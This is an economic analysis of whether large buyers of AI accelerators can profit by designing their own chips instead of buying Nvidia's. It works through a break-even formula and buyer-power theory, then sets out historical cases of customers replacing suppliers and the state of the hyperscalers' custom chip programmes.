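Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, but so did Cisco in 2000, so a backlog doesn't prove that customers need everything they have ordered. Nvidia's customers would find it harder to place duplicate orders than Cisco's did, because accelerators are useless without data centres and power, which are also scarce. A hyperscaler could still order both Nvidia's chips and its own custom chips for the same buildings and decide later which to install.

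The customers' own sales are better evidence. On its August call, NVIDIA said the cloud industry's backlog, the work customers have contracted for but not yet received, was above $2 trillion. It expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend $1.3 trillion on capital projects in 2027. Lucent's borrowers had little revenue, while Anthropic alone now brings in $17 billion a quarter.

But much of the backlog comes from a few AI developers, who have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments, for example, include payments to the same cloud companies. If Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't pay, the cloud companies would lose part of their backlog and probably order fewer chips. Nvidia would still owe its suppliers for the parts, and its shares in both developers would be worth less.

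Nvidia's promises seem to protect memory makers such as Micron and SK Hynix against the next glut, because Nvidia takes on some of the risk of overbuilding. But past agreements haven't always held. Most of Micron's sales were under long-term agreements before its slump in 2022, and its customers cut their orders anyway.

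## Working out whether a buyer can afford to build its own

A seller that never lends to its customers can still lose them if they learn to make the tool themselves. Working out whether a buyer can afford to build its own is harder for AI chips than for the mining company's forge, because a buyer's own chip usually does less work than the best merchant chip.

### The break-even number

The calculation needs four inputs. F is the fixed cost of designing the chip, which the buyer pays once. The buyer's own chips cost c each, and a merchant chip costs P. Each of the buyer's own chips does r times the work of a merchant chip, so if r is 0.5, two of them replace one merchant chip.

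A buyer that makes N chips spends F + cN. Getting the same work from the seller would take rN merchant chips, at a cost of rPN. Building is therefore cheaper when

N > F / (rP − c)

The part in brackets is the saving on each chip. If it is zero or negative, building never pays, however many chips the buyer needs.

Suppose F is $1 billion, c is $10,000, P is $30,000 and r is 0.5. Each of the buyer's own chips replaces $15,000 worth of merchant chips and costs $10,000, so it saves $5,000. The buyer recovers its $1 billion after 200,000 chips.

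Solving the same equation for P gives the highest price the seller can charge before building becomes cheaper:

P = (c + F/N) / r

For a buyer that would make one million chips, the design adds $1,000 to the cost of each chip, bringing it to $11,000. The buyer needs two of its own chips to replace one merchant chip, so the seller can charge at most $22,000. If a merchant chip costs $7,500 to make, the seller's gross margin falls from 75 percent to about 66 percent.

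The seller's best protection is a better chip. If the seller's next model costs the same but cuts r to 0.3, each of the buyer's chips costs $10,000 but replaces only $9,000 worth of merchant chips, so building never saves money. The price cap rises to about $36,700.

### Real costs and prices

Estimates of F vary widely. *OpenAI's secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape* (Kowatek) cites industry experts who told Reuters that one version of an AI processor could cost up to $500 million to design, and perhaps twice that with software and supporting hardware. SemiAnalysis put the cost at $50 to $75 million, including software, for start-ups it had worked with, though their chips used an older manufacturing process. GMT8 Press (2026) reported that Meta paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025, but this covered components as well as design work.

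This uncertainty matters little for a large buyer. In the example above, raising F from $75 million to $2.3 billion raises the price cap from $20,150 to $24,600, while the fall in r from 0.5 to 0.3 moved it by almost $15,000.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPU v7, and cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about $4,000 for Amazon's Trainium2. It estimates that Nvidia's Hopper chips sold for around $25,000 in 2025 and its Blackwell chips for roughly $33,000 to $49,000, depending on the version. Epoch AI also estimated the production cost of one Blackwell chip in *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce*, and that figure is close to the $7,500 in the example.

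The table uses these figures with a design cost of $1 billion. The price cap assumes the buyer would build one million of its own chips. The values of r come from arithmetic speed on paper. Trainium2 is about 66 percent as fast as the H100, a Hopper chip, and the GB200 version of Blackwell is about two and a half times as fast.

| Buyer's own chip | Merchant chip | c | P | r | Break-even number | Price cap |
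|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | H100 | $4,000 | $25,000 | 0.66 | 80,000 | $7,600 |
| Trainium2 | GB200 | $4,000 | $37,500 | 0.26 | 174,000 | $19,200 |
| TPU v7 | GB200 | $12,000 | $37,500 | 0.9 | 46,000 | $14,400 |

Both companies are far past these break-even numbers. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* put Broadcom's TPU shipments at about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

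All three caps are far below what Nvidia charges, yet hyperscalers buy more than half of its data-centre products. If a buyer could get as many TPUs as it wanted for $13,000 each, including the design, and still paid $37,500 for a GB200, it would be acting as if a TPU did about a third of a GB200's work or less. That may be right for some tasks, because comparing chips by arithmetic speed ignores memory, software and the links between chips. Buyers also can't get as many of their own chips as they want.

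### What raises the cost of building

Software is the cost buyers can most easily underestimate. A buyer that gives up Nvidia's CUDA platform must write or adapt its own tools and keep updating them as AI models change. Some of this cost belongs in F. The rest shows up as a lower r, because a chip with poor software sits idle much of the time. If the software in the $30,000 example lets the buyer's chip do only 70 percent of the expected work, r drops from 0.5 to 0.35 and the saving per chip drops from $5,000 to $500. The buyer then needs two million chips to break even.

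Slower chips also need more space and equipment. Suppose it costs $10,000 to house and power either kind of chip over its life. Two of the buyer's own chips then cost $40,000, the same as one merchant chip, so the buyer saves nothing to put toward the design. A slower chip often draws less power, which reduces the extra cost.

The buyer also has to compete with Nvidia for scarce suppliers. TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and also joins each processor to its memory in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia uses 63 to 70 percent of TSMC's capacity for the main version of this step, though that capacity is growing, from at most 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to an expected 90,000 or more at the end of 2026.

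Memory accounted for 63 percent of component spending on AI chips by late 2025, up from 52 percent in early 2024. If more expensive memory adds $2,000 to the cost of the buyer's chip and the seller raises its price by the same amount, the break-even number in the example rises from 200,000 to 250,000. This is because the buyer's chip does half the work of the seller's, so the buyer needs twice as much memory for the same result.

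A shortage of merchant chips can also make building more attractive. A company that can't buy enough of them may value extra computing power at more than the merchant price, so it may build its own chip even if that chip looks too expensive in the formula. This works only if the company can get factory capacity that its usual seller wouldn't have used to make chips for it.

A delay can make building a chip more expensive than buying one. The first trial production of a new design costs tens of millions of dollars and typically takes about six months, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, and a design that doesn't work needs another round. Meanwhile, merchant chips improve. Epoch AI found that the computation a dollar buys has roughly doubled every two and a half years, so the merchant price of a given amount of work falls by about 24 percent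 a year. If the chip in the example arrives a year late, it replaces about $11,400 worth of merchant chips instead of $15,000, and the break-even number rises to about 730,000. If it arrives 18 months late, it never breaks even.

The buyer also carries the risk that its plans change. A company that is certain to need 300,000 of its own chips gains $500 million by building. A company with an even chance of cancelling the project after paying for the design loses $250 million on average. A company can resell merchant chips it no longer needs, but few other companies can use a chip designed for one buyer's software and data centres.

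### Why the threat alone lowers the price

A buyer that could build its own chips may get most of the benefit without making any. In the example, the company that could build one million chips would otherwise buy 500,000 from the seller, which earns a gross profit of $22,500 on each at full price. If the seller won't cut its price and the buyer leaves, the seller loses $11.25 billion of gross profit. If it cuts the price by $8,000 a chip, to $22,000, it gives up $4 billion and keeps $7.25 billion.

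Suppose other customers, too small to design their own chips, buy another 1.5 million. If the seller cut the price to $22,000 for everyone, its gross profit would be $29 billion. If it kept the price at $30,000 and lost the big buyer, its gross profit would be $33.75 billion. Charging the big buyer $22,000 and everyone else $30,000 would raise gross profit to $41 billion, so the seller wants to give the discount only to the customer that can build its own chips.

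In *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination* (1987), the economist Michael Katz studied a seller with a monopoly on an input, whose customers differ in how easily they could make it themselves. *Price Discrimination in Input Markets* (2010) describes these customers as a large chain and the small local stores it competes with. Katz showed that, under reasonable assumptions, every buyer pays more when the seller can charge different prices than when it must charge everyone the same. In other cases, some pay more and others less. Separate prices can still benefit the economy as a whole if they stop the chain from building its own supply at a higher cost than the seller's.

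Small buyers therefore can't count on a hyperscaler's bargaining power to lower their own prices. In the example, they would benefit if they bought only 500,000 chips and the seller had to charge everyone the same price, because the seller would then earn more by cutting that price than by losing the big buyer. Nvidia can charge different buyers different prices. SemiAnalysis estimated that racks of 72 GB200 chips cost between $3.2 million and $3.5 million, with different prices for hyperscalers and AI clouds. This difference fits Katz's model, but ordinary discounts for large orders could also explain it.

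The threat to build has to be credible. Daniel O'Brien, in *The welfare effects of third-degree price discrimination in intermediate good markets* (2014), extended Katz's model to customers who bargain over prices. He found that separate prices often lower the average price buyers pay when the chain can't credibly threaten to build. In the chip example, the threat stops being credible when r falls to 0.3, because the seller knows the buyer would lose money by carrying it out.

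Paying for a design is one way to make the threat to build believable. Once the buyer has spent the $1 billion, it compares the merchant price only with the $10,000 cost of each extra chip, so the cap on the merchant price falls from $22,000 to $20,000. On 500,000 merchant chips, the buyer would save $5 billion compared with the original price, even if it never manufactured its own chip. The Decoder reported that OpenAI saw its first chip mainly as leverage in negotiations with suppliers.

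Michael Porter's *Competitive Strategy* (1980), a standard text on how companies compete, lists the main sources of buyers' power. They include buying a large share of the seller's output, spending heavily on the product, being able to switch easily and being able to threaten backward integration, which means making the product themselves. The biggest AI chip buyers clearly have the first two. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Software makes it harder for them to switch.

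### Why buyers make part and buy the rest

Porter also described tapered integration, in which a company makes some of a component itself and buys the rest. General Motors and Ford did this with car parts. Their threat to make more of the parts themselves was therefore credible, and they learned what the parts cost to produce, which helped them negotiate with suppliers.

A company may also do best to build AI chips for some tasks and buy them for others, because r depends on the task. It might run a few models for millions of users and also do research that changes every month. The first kind of work is steady enough for its engineers to design a chip around. If r is 0.5 for that work and it needs 400,000 of the company's own chips, building saves $1 billion after the design cost. If r is 0.3 for the research, each of the company's own chips costs $1,000 more than the merchant chips it replaces,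 so the company should buy merchant chips for the research. OpenAI designed its first chip to run models rather than train them, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

Uncertain demand leads to the same split. A buyer can build its own chips for the demand it is sure of and buy merchant chips for the rest, which leaves the seller with the less predictable orders. Cloud companies also need merchant chips for customers whose software runs on them. Meta (2026) committed to more than a gigawatt of chips that it is developing with Broadcom, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it had also agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD's chips and millions of Nvidia's.

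Even companies that design their own chips pay other companies to do most of the remaining work. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI considered building its own chip factories but dropped the idea because of the cost and time. Google draws up the overall plan for its TPUs, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design and orders the chips from TSMC.

The same calculation therefore applies to Broadcom as to Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU v7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to produce, so Google could save about $7,000 a chip by taking over Broadcom's part. If that cost Google another $1 billion, it would break even after about 143,000 chips. Amazon has already gone further by buying the chip designer Annapurna Labs and using outside design firms for less of the work, which is probably one reason Trainium2 costs it so little.

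### When companies make what they could buy

The break-even formula compares production costs and leaves out the cost of dealing with a supplier. Ronald Coase argued in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) that companies exist largely because it is costly to find suppliers, negotiate prices and write contracts. He argued that a company keeps bringing work inside until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it.

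Oliver Williamson later explained that those costs are highest when one side has to make an investment that is worth little outside the relationship and the future is too uncertain for a contract to cover everything. Once that side has invested, the other can demand better terms. Economists call this hold-up, and owning the supplier is one way to prevent it.

A company that has written years of software for CUDA depends on Nvidia, which could raise its prices or refuse to supply it. The company might therefore design its own chip as insurance, even if that costs slightly more than buying. Broadcom faces the opposite risk, dependence on its customer, when it designs a chip that only Meta can use. The two companies have committed to a plan for several generations of chips. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, joined Meta's board in 2024, and in April 2026 he decided to give up the seat and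 advise Meta on its custom chips instead.

George Stigler, by contrast, expected companies to rely more on specialist suppliers as their industry grew. In *The Division of Labor Is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (1951), he argued that companies in a young industry often have to make their own specialised equipment because nobody sells it. As the industry grows, there is enough demand for specialists to take over each task at lower cost. When it shrinks, the surviving companies take the work back.

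The AI supply chain looks much as Stigler expected, with separate companies for chip design, manufacturing, memory and servers. A specialist can also spread its design costs over more chips. If a design costs $1 billion, a merchant seller that makes five million chips pays $200 a chip for it, while a buyer that makes one million of its own pays $1,000. But that $800 difference is far smaller than the $22,500 that the seller in the example adds to its production cost. Specialists keep customers by passing on some of their savings, and a seller with a 75 percent margin passes on few of them. Growth has also made the largest customers big enough to pay for their own designs.

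### How suppliers with a few big customers fare

If large buyers can force prices down, suppliers that depend on them should earn less. Accounting researchers have tested this on American listed companies, which must disclose customers that account for more than 10 percent of their sales.

*Customer-Base Concentration* (Patatoukas, 2012) found the opposite in a study of 45,442 supplier relationships between 1977 and 2006. The average supplier had 1.8 major customers, each accounting for 22 percent of its sales. According to strategy+business' *Suppliers Benefit from Having Just a Few Big Customers*, suppliers whose sales were concentrated among fewer customers had a 2.2 percent higher return on assets (profit divided by total assets) and a 4.7 percent higher return on shareholders' equity. Their gross margins were lower, but they spent less on selling and administration and kept less stock.

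Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2013), in *Customer-base concentration, profitability and distress across the corporate life cycle*, included the companies with operating losses that Patatoukas had left out. About a fifth of their 49,760 yearly observations of suppliers from 1977 to 2007 showed operating losses. They measured concentration by squaring each major customer's share of a supplier's sales and adding up the squares. A supplier with one customer scores 1, and one with two major customers at 30 percent each scores 0.18.

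Among companies that had been public for seven years or less, average return on assets was −0.7 percent for the fifth with the least concentrated customer bases and −8.9 percent for the fifth with the most concentrated. The most concentrated fifth spent 69 percent of sales on selling and administration, compared with 38 percent for the least concentrated. For older companies, the relationship disappeared after controlling for size, growth and debt. Of 2,431 newly listed companies, 415 failed within seven years, and those with concentrated customer bases were more likely to fail.

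Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan think the reason is that a young supplier spends heavily on serving one customer and can't easily use that investment for anyone else. In the version published in 2016, they concluded that customer concentration hurts profits early in a relationship and helps them as it matures. That fits Williamson's argument, although a weak young company may also depend on one customer because it couldn't attract others.

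Other researchers doubt that suppliers gain from customer concentration at all. *The Effect of Major Customer Concentration on Firm Profitability* (Hui, Liang and Yeung, 2018) found that suppliers with more concentrated customers had lower profits, while their major customers had higher profits, which suggests that the customers were taking a larger share. The effect was weaker for more powerful suppliers and also appeared when major customers merged. *Customer-Base Concentration, Investment, and Profitability* (Cohen and Li, 2020) found that supplier profits fell with concentration when the big customers were companies but rose when they were government bodies, and attributed this to more predictable government demand.

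Nvidia is a poor match for the typical company in these studies. The average supplier in Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan's sample was worth $806 million. Hyperscalers provide about 52 percent of Nvidia's sales, and if five of them split those purchases equally, its customer concentration score would be about 0.05, half the sample's average. The score also doesn't measure whether customers can build the product themselves, which matters more for Nvidia's prices.

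The finding about gross margins is more useful because Patatoukas's paper and the one by Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan agree on it. Even among profitable suppliers, those with concentrated customers had lower gross margins, and they made up for it by spending less on running the business. Nvidia has little room to do that, because its operating expenses were about $9 billion in the October quarter, or 8 percent of sales. Cutting all of them wouldn't make up for a fall in gross margin from 75 to 66 percent.

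## What happened when large customers replaced their suppliers

Large customers have often carried out threats to make a part themselves. Some of the suppliers they left went bankrupt within a few years, while others later sold more than before.

### Apple and Imagination Technologies

Imagination Technologies, a British company, designed graphics processors and licensed the designs to chip makers. Apple used them in iPhones, iPads and watches and paid a small royalty on each device. On 3 April 2017 Imagination announced that Apple was designing its own graphics chips and would stop using Imagination's technology in new products within 15 months to two years. Imagination's shares fell more than 70 percent, then recovered slightly to 105 pence, which left them down 61 percent (Rahim 2017, *Apple Announcement Causes Imagination Tech Shares to Crash More Than 70%*).

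Apple provided 45 percent of Imagination Technologies' revenue in the year to April 2017, about £65 million of £145 million, according to the company's *Strong set of results following successful restructuring* (2017). Imagination had almost no direct costs on this income, because it did most of its design work years before a device went on sale. Without this income, that year's adjusted operating profit of £29 million would have been a loss of about £36 million.

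The two companies disagreed about how much warning Imagination had. Apple said it stopped accepting new designs in late 2015, moved to a lower royalty rate in 2016 and gave notice on 9 February 2017, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at Supplier Imagination for 'Inaccurate and Misleading' Statements* (2017). Imagination said Apple had told it only at the end of March. Investors had one public clue in March 2016, when Apple confirmed that it had discussed buying Imagination but didn't plan to make an offer.

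A lower price probably wouldn't have kept Apple as a customer. It paid roughly 30 cents for each iPhone and iPad it sold. Some analysts thought Apple might be bargaining for a lower royalty, but Apple said it needed "unique and differentiating" technology. A buyer that wants distinctive technology may build a part even if it would save nothing under the break-even formula.

Imagination's bank loans were due in June 2018, and its directors warned of significant doubt about whether it could stay in business. In September 2017 it agreed to a £550 million sale to a company backed by Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm with Chinese funding (Meyer, 2017, *Spurned Apple Supplier Imagination Finds a China-Backed Buyer*). Imagination Technologies put the offer at 182 pence a share, about a third below the price before the April announcement. Also in September, Apple launched iPhones with a graphics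 processor it had designed itself.

Apple returned to Imagination Technologies in January 2020, signing a new multi-year licence for a wider range of its technology in return for undisclosed fees (Imagination Technologies, *Imagination and Apple Sign New Agreement*, 2020). Apple had been designing its own graphics processors for more than two years by then, so Imagination's patents probably still had some value to it.

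### Apple and Intel

In June 2020 Apple announced that it would replace Intel's processors in its Mac computers with its own. The first new Macs went on sale that November, and the last model switched in June 2023. Apple had bought the chip designer P.A. Semi in 2008 and had put its own processors in iPhones since 2010, so by 2020 its engineers had ten years of practice on a product that sold in far greater numbers than the Mac.

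Intel's shares fell by as much as 9 percent in a day in April 2018, when Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to replace Intel's processors with its own, two years before the switch began. But Apple accounted for only an estimated 2 to 5 percent of Intel's sales, or at most about $4 billion a year. Dell, Lenovo and HP together provided almost 40 percent, and they couldn't switch to Apple's processors because Apple doesn't sell them to other computer makers. Intel's sales rose slightly in 2021, to $79 billion, and its gross margin was still about 55 percent.

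In 2022 Intel's sales fell by about $16 billion, far more than the loss of Apple's business could explain. The main causes were the PC slump and the loss of customers to AMD. Intel was years late with a new manufacturing process, while TSMC kept improving and could make the chips that Apple and AMD designed. Apple's departure had been an early sign that Intel could lose customers this way, but investors who looked only at Apple's small share of Intel's sales would have missed it.

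### Apple and Qualcomm's modems

Qualcomm supplied Apple with modems, the chips that connect phones to the mobile network. It also owned patents that phone makers had to license even if they used another company's modems. Apple sued Qualcomm over its fees in January 2017, and the factories that assembled iPhones stopped paying royalties. Qualcomm's licensing revenue fell from $7.7 billion in its 2016 financial year to $4.6 billion in 2019.

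Apple had also begun buying modems from Intel, but Intel struggled to produce a 5G modem. Apple and Qualcomm settled on 16 April 2019, and Apple signed a six-year patent licence and an agreement to buy Qualcomm's modems. Intel gave up on 5G phone modems the same day. Qualcomm's shares rose 23 percent.

In July 2019 Apple agreed to buy most of Intel's modem business, with about 2,200 employees, for $1 billion. Apple's first modem went on sale more than five years later, in the iPhone 16e in February 2025. In 2021 Qualcomm told investors to assume that it would supply modems for only a fifth of the iPhones launched in 2023, but it supplied nearly all of them. A modem has to work with networks all over the world, including old ones, and testing it takes years.

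Qualcomm used the time to sell more chips to makers of Android phones and cars. Apple provided roughly a fifth of Qualcomm's sales, yet total sales rose from $24 billion in the 2019 financial year to $44 billion in 2025. Apple still pays Qualcomm patent royalties on phones that use Apple's own modem, and licensing is Qualcomm's most profitable business.

### Cloud companies and Cisco's switches

Switches pass data between the computers in a data centre. *Jupiter Rising* (Singh, Ong and colleagues, 2016) describes why Google started building its own. In 2004 Google found its conventional network expensive and hard to manage, and even the largest switches on sale couldn't connect as many servers as it wanted.

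Google's first attempt to build its own data-centre network, in 2005, put switch chips inside ordinary servers. The servers crashed and restarted too often, and the network never carried real traffic. The second version went into use in 2006 alongside the old network, with a "Big Red Button" that sent traffic back to the old one if the new one failed. By 2012, Google's fifth design could carry about 650 times as much data across a data centre as its 2004 network.

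Google replaced companies like Cisco, which built chips into finished switches and wrote the software, but it still bought the chips from outside companies. Chip makers such as Broadcom could sell to both Google and the switch companies.

Google's paper first appeared in 2015, ten years after Google's first attempt, which was too late to give Cisco's investors much warning. Facebook was more open. In 2011 it helped found the Open Compute Project to share designs for data-centre equipment, and in 2014 it announced a switch called Wedge. It later published the design, so contract manufacturers could sell the switch to other companies.

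Cisco's share of sales of fast data-centre switches fell from roughly two-thirds in the early 2010s to less than half by 2020. It doesn't publish its margin on sales to cloud companies, but its overall gross margin rose from 61 percent in its 2012 financial year to 63 percent in 2019. Its total sales grew by only 13 percent over those seven years. Most of Cisco's customers were ordinary companies, phone operators and governments that wanted a wide range of features and someone to call when the network failed, and few could build their own switches.

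Some of the business went to Arista, a newer switch maker, which had sales of $2.4 billion and a gross margin of about 64 percent in 2019. Microsoft accounted for 27 percent of its sales in 2018. Cloud companies were therefore willing to pay a high margin to an outside supplier that suited them better than Cisco did.

*Jupiter Evolving* (2022) reported that Google's later redesign of its network had cut capital cost by 30 percent and power use by 41 percent.

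### Sand for fracking

To get oil and gas out of shale, companies pump water and sand into a well at high pressure, and the sand holds the cracks in the rock open. Wisconsin and Minnesota have the best sand for this, but it is heavy. JPT's *Looking for Fracturing Sand That Is Cheap and Local* estimated that moving it from Wisconsin to the Permian Basin, the big oilfield in Texas and New Mexico, cost $65 a ton, more than the sand itself usually cost.

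After oil prices crashed in 2014, producers looked for savings and found that weaker local sand often worked well enough. By spring 2019, mining companies had opened more than a dozen mines in west Texas and Oklahoma in a year and a half, according to an analyst quoted by Wisconsin Public Radio. A manager at one Texas supplier told JPT that the boom in mines was like "a gold rush". A few producers, including EOG and Pioneer, invested in their own mines, but most switched to a different supplier.

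Sand suppliers were failing before the pandemic sharply cut drilling in 2020. Emerge Energy Services, which had mines in Wisconsin, went bankrupt in July 2019. It sold more than 94 percent of its sand to the oil and gas industry, and two customers provided 38 percent of its revenue, according to Reorg (2019). That November, the trade magazine E&P reported that Permian sand prices were down about 80 percent from their peak. Demand had grown by 50 percent in two years, but supply had grown nearly three times as much.

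National figures help to separate the two causes. They cover all industrial sand, including sand for glass and foundries.

| Year | Sand sold or used (million tons) | Average price per ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 123 | $56.40 |
| 2019 | 114 | $47.30 |
| 2020 | 71 | $29.50 |
| 2023 | 136 | $43.40 |

The figures for 2018 and 2019 and the tonnage for 2020 come from the U.S. Geological Survey's *Sand and Gravel (Construction)* (2021), which also covers industrial sand. U.S. Geological Survey (2025) later cut its estimate of the 2020 price from $45 to $29.50. The tonnage for 2023 comes from U.S. Geological Survey (2026).

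In 2019, before the pandemic, the price fell by 16 percent and tonnage by 7 percent. In 2020 both fell by about 38 percent. By 2023 customers were using more sand than in 2018, but the price was still 23 percent lower. The pandemic therefore caused most of the temporary collapse in tonnage, and the new mines probably kept the price from fully recovering. Average margins may have fallen by less than prices, since some local sand is cheaper to produce.

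Three large frac sand suppliers, Vista, Covia and Hi-Crush, went bankrupt in June and July 2020. Vista blamed the pandemic. It mined its sand in Texas, so the move away from northern sand can't have been its main problem. Covia was hurt by both the pandemic and the move to local sand. Star Tribune's *Owner of Minnesota's largest frac sand mine files for bankruptcy* (2020) reported that Covia owed $100 million a year on its debts and about $90 million a year for railway wagons, which it had leased before customers switched to local sand.

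Covia went bankrupt even though makers of glass, ceramics and other industrial products provided 46 percent of its revenue in 2019, according to its *Form 10-K*. U.S. Silica, a competitor that avoided bankruptcy, relied more heavily on oil and gas and paid $95 million in interest that year. But it had opened two mines in west Texas, and some customers had to pay penalties when they took less sand than they had promised. The glut still hurt it. U.S. Silica's *Form 8-K* (2020) reported record tonnage for oil and gas in 2019 and a write-down of $364 million in the last quarter. In the third quarter, the company had earned about $13 a ton before overheads from oil and gas customers and about $47 from industrial ones.

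### Buyers that built and gave up

Pioneer, one of the producers with its own sand, later found it cheaper to buy. *Pioneer Buys Sand Miner (PXD, EOG)* (Ausick, 2012) reported that Pioneer paid $297 million for its main sand supplier and expected to save $65 to $70 million a year, enough to recover the price in about four and a half years. But its mine at Brady, in central Texas, was much farther from its wells than the new mines were. Mining Connection's *Pioneer Natural Resources to Decommission Brady Sand Mine, Texas* (December 2018) reported that Pioneer would close the mine, save about $400,000 a well by buying local sand, and take a charge of $350 to $400 million.

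Ford kept its steel mill for much longer. In the 1920s Henry Ford added steelmaking to the company's River Rouge complex near Detroit because he didn't want to depend on outside suppliers. Ford also mined iron ore and carried it to the plant on its own ships. By the early 1980s foreign steelmakers were often cheaper, cars contained less steel, and the mill needed expensive modernisation. Ford tried to sell it to the Japanese steelmaker Nippon Kokan, but the talks failed. It sold the mill in 1989 and remained its largest customer. The separate company, Rouge Steel, went bankrupt in 2003.

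Steelmakers that sold to many customers could spread the cost of new equipment over more tons than Ford could. The break-even formula counts the fixed cost once, but Ford had to keep paying it to stay competitive. Chip buyers face the same problem much more often, because they need a new design every year or two.

### What separated the suppliers that kept their margins

| Supplier | Dependence on large customers | Time customers took to replace it | Result |
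|---|---|---|---|
| Imagination | Apple, 45% of sales | About 2 years | Sold for a third less than its earlier share price |
| Intel | Apple, 2–5% | 3 years from the announcement | Sales rose in the first full year |
| Qualcomm | Apple, about 20% | More than 5 years to the first modem | Sales rose by more than 80% |
| Cisco | No customer above 10% | 2 years to Google's first working network | Lost market share but kept its overall margin |
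| Emerge | Two customers, 38% | About 2 years | Bankrupt |

Intel and Cisco were protected by their other customers, who couldn't leave the way Apple and Google did. A PC maker couldn't buy Apple's processor, and a hospital couldn't build a network like Google's. Sand suppliers also had plenty of customers, but any of those customers could buy from a Texas mine instead, so many left at once.

Qualcomm's patents were much harder to avoid than Imagination's. Many of them covered inventions that are part of the mobile standards, so any phone that connects to a mobile network has to use them. Imagination's patents covered its own ways of drawing graphics, which Apple could at least try to design around.

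A supplier whose part is hard to replace has time to respond, and the result depends on how it uses that time. Intel's processors were at least as hard to replace as Qualcomm's modems, but Intel fell behind while Apple was learning to design its own. Qualcomm kept improving its modems, which made them harder for Apple to match. A supplier with large fixed debt payments may also run out of money before it can find new customers, as Covia did.

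These cases can't show how often suppliers survive, because they are famous partly for being dramatic. Customers usually keep quiet when they use their own design to win a discount, or cancel one before outsiders hear of it. Three of the cases also involve Apple, and few companies have as much money or as many chip engineers. To estimate the odds, a researcher would need to list every supplier with a dominant customer in a given year and follow them all. Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan's study of newly listed suppliers came close, but it counted failures from every cause.

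## How far custom AI chips have cut into Nvidia's profits

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all designed their own AI chips, and Google and Amazon have each installed more than a million. These chips have had little visible effect on Nvidia's profits. Its gross margin rose from 73.4 percent to 74.8 percent in the year to October 2026, while its sales doubled. Custom chips have probably slightly slowed the growth of its sales to hyperscalers, but accelerators of every kind are scarce, so the companies that make their own still buy Nvidia's.

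### The five main programmes

TSMC manufactures all five companies' chips. The cost claims below come from the companies themselves.

| Chip | Design partner | Number of chips | Main work | Claimed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU | Broadcom | About 800,000 shipped in the third quarter of 2026 | Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models | Good value, but no figure |
| Amazon Trainium | Marvell, Alchip | 1.4 million Trainium2 by early 2026 | Claude | 30–40% better value than renting Nvidia chips from Amazon |
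| Microsoft Maia | Marvell | Not disclosed | OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | 30% more work per dollar than Microsoft's newest other hardware |
| Meta MTIA | Broadcom | Hundreds of thousands | Choosing posts and advertisements | 44% cheaper than graphics processors |
| OpenAI Jalapeño | Broadcom | First shipments in 2026 | Running OpenAI's models | About half the cost of a graphics processor |

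Google has been designing custom AI chips the longest. In 2013 its engineers calculated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would have to double its computing capacity, so they designed a chip, the TPU, to handle the work. The first TPU ran AI models 29 times as fast as an ordinary processor, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million TPUs. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, attributed the choice to the chips' price and performance.

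Anthropic is also the biggest outside user of Amazon's Trainium chips, with Claude running on more than a million of them, by Peake's account. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to use two gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Amazon has invested billions in both developers, so some of its success with outside customers may depend on the same kind of support that Nvidia gives its own customers.

The claims about cost are hard to compare. Amazon compared the rent for Trainium2 with the rent for Nvidia chips on its own cloud, where it sets both prices. Meta's figure comes from a 2025 paper by its engineers and covers the models that rank posts and advertisements, the work they designed the chip for. Broadcom's claim of half the cost, made on its September earnings call and reported in *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026), is about chips for running models. Each company measured its chip on the tasks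 that suit it best, so the savings on other work are probably smaller.

OpenAI has the newest custom-chip programme. It plans to install ten gigawatts of chips designed with Broadcom by the end of 2029, but it still mostly uses Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

### Chips that arrived late or never

Microsoft had hoped to produce its second Maia chip in 2025. Design changes and staff departures delayed it by about six months, and Microsoft launched it in January 2026. In 2022, Meta abandoned an early chip for running AI models after a small trial and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips instead. Meta's later chips worked well enough to use widely, though mostly for ranking.

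Tesla gave up on its own training chip, at least for a while. In 2021 it unveiled Dojo, a supercomputer built on that chip to train its self-driving software. Elon Musk said in July 2023 that Tesla would spend more than $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. In September 2023 analysts at Morgan Stanley suggested that Dojo could add as much as $500 billion to Tesla's value, and the shares rose 10 percent in a day. In August 2025 Musk broke up the team and called the second version of Dojo "an evolutionary dead end". He said it made no sense for Tesla to split its resources between Dojo and the very different chip it designs for its cars. In January 2026 he said work on a third version would resume.

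Tesla probably needed too few chips to justify designing its own. In mid-2025 its main training centre had computing power equal to about 67,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The earlier estimate for Google's TPU v7 put the break-even point at 46,000 chips, which on paper equal roughly 106,000 H100s. Even if Dojo had been as good as a TPU, Tesla would have needed a good deal more computing power to recover a $1 billion design cost.

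### Custom chips' share of AI computing

Counting chips is misleading because some do several times as much work as others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore converts chip counts into H100 equivalents. It divides the number of low-precision calculations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

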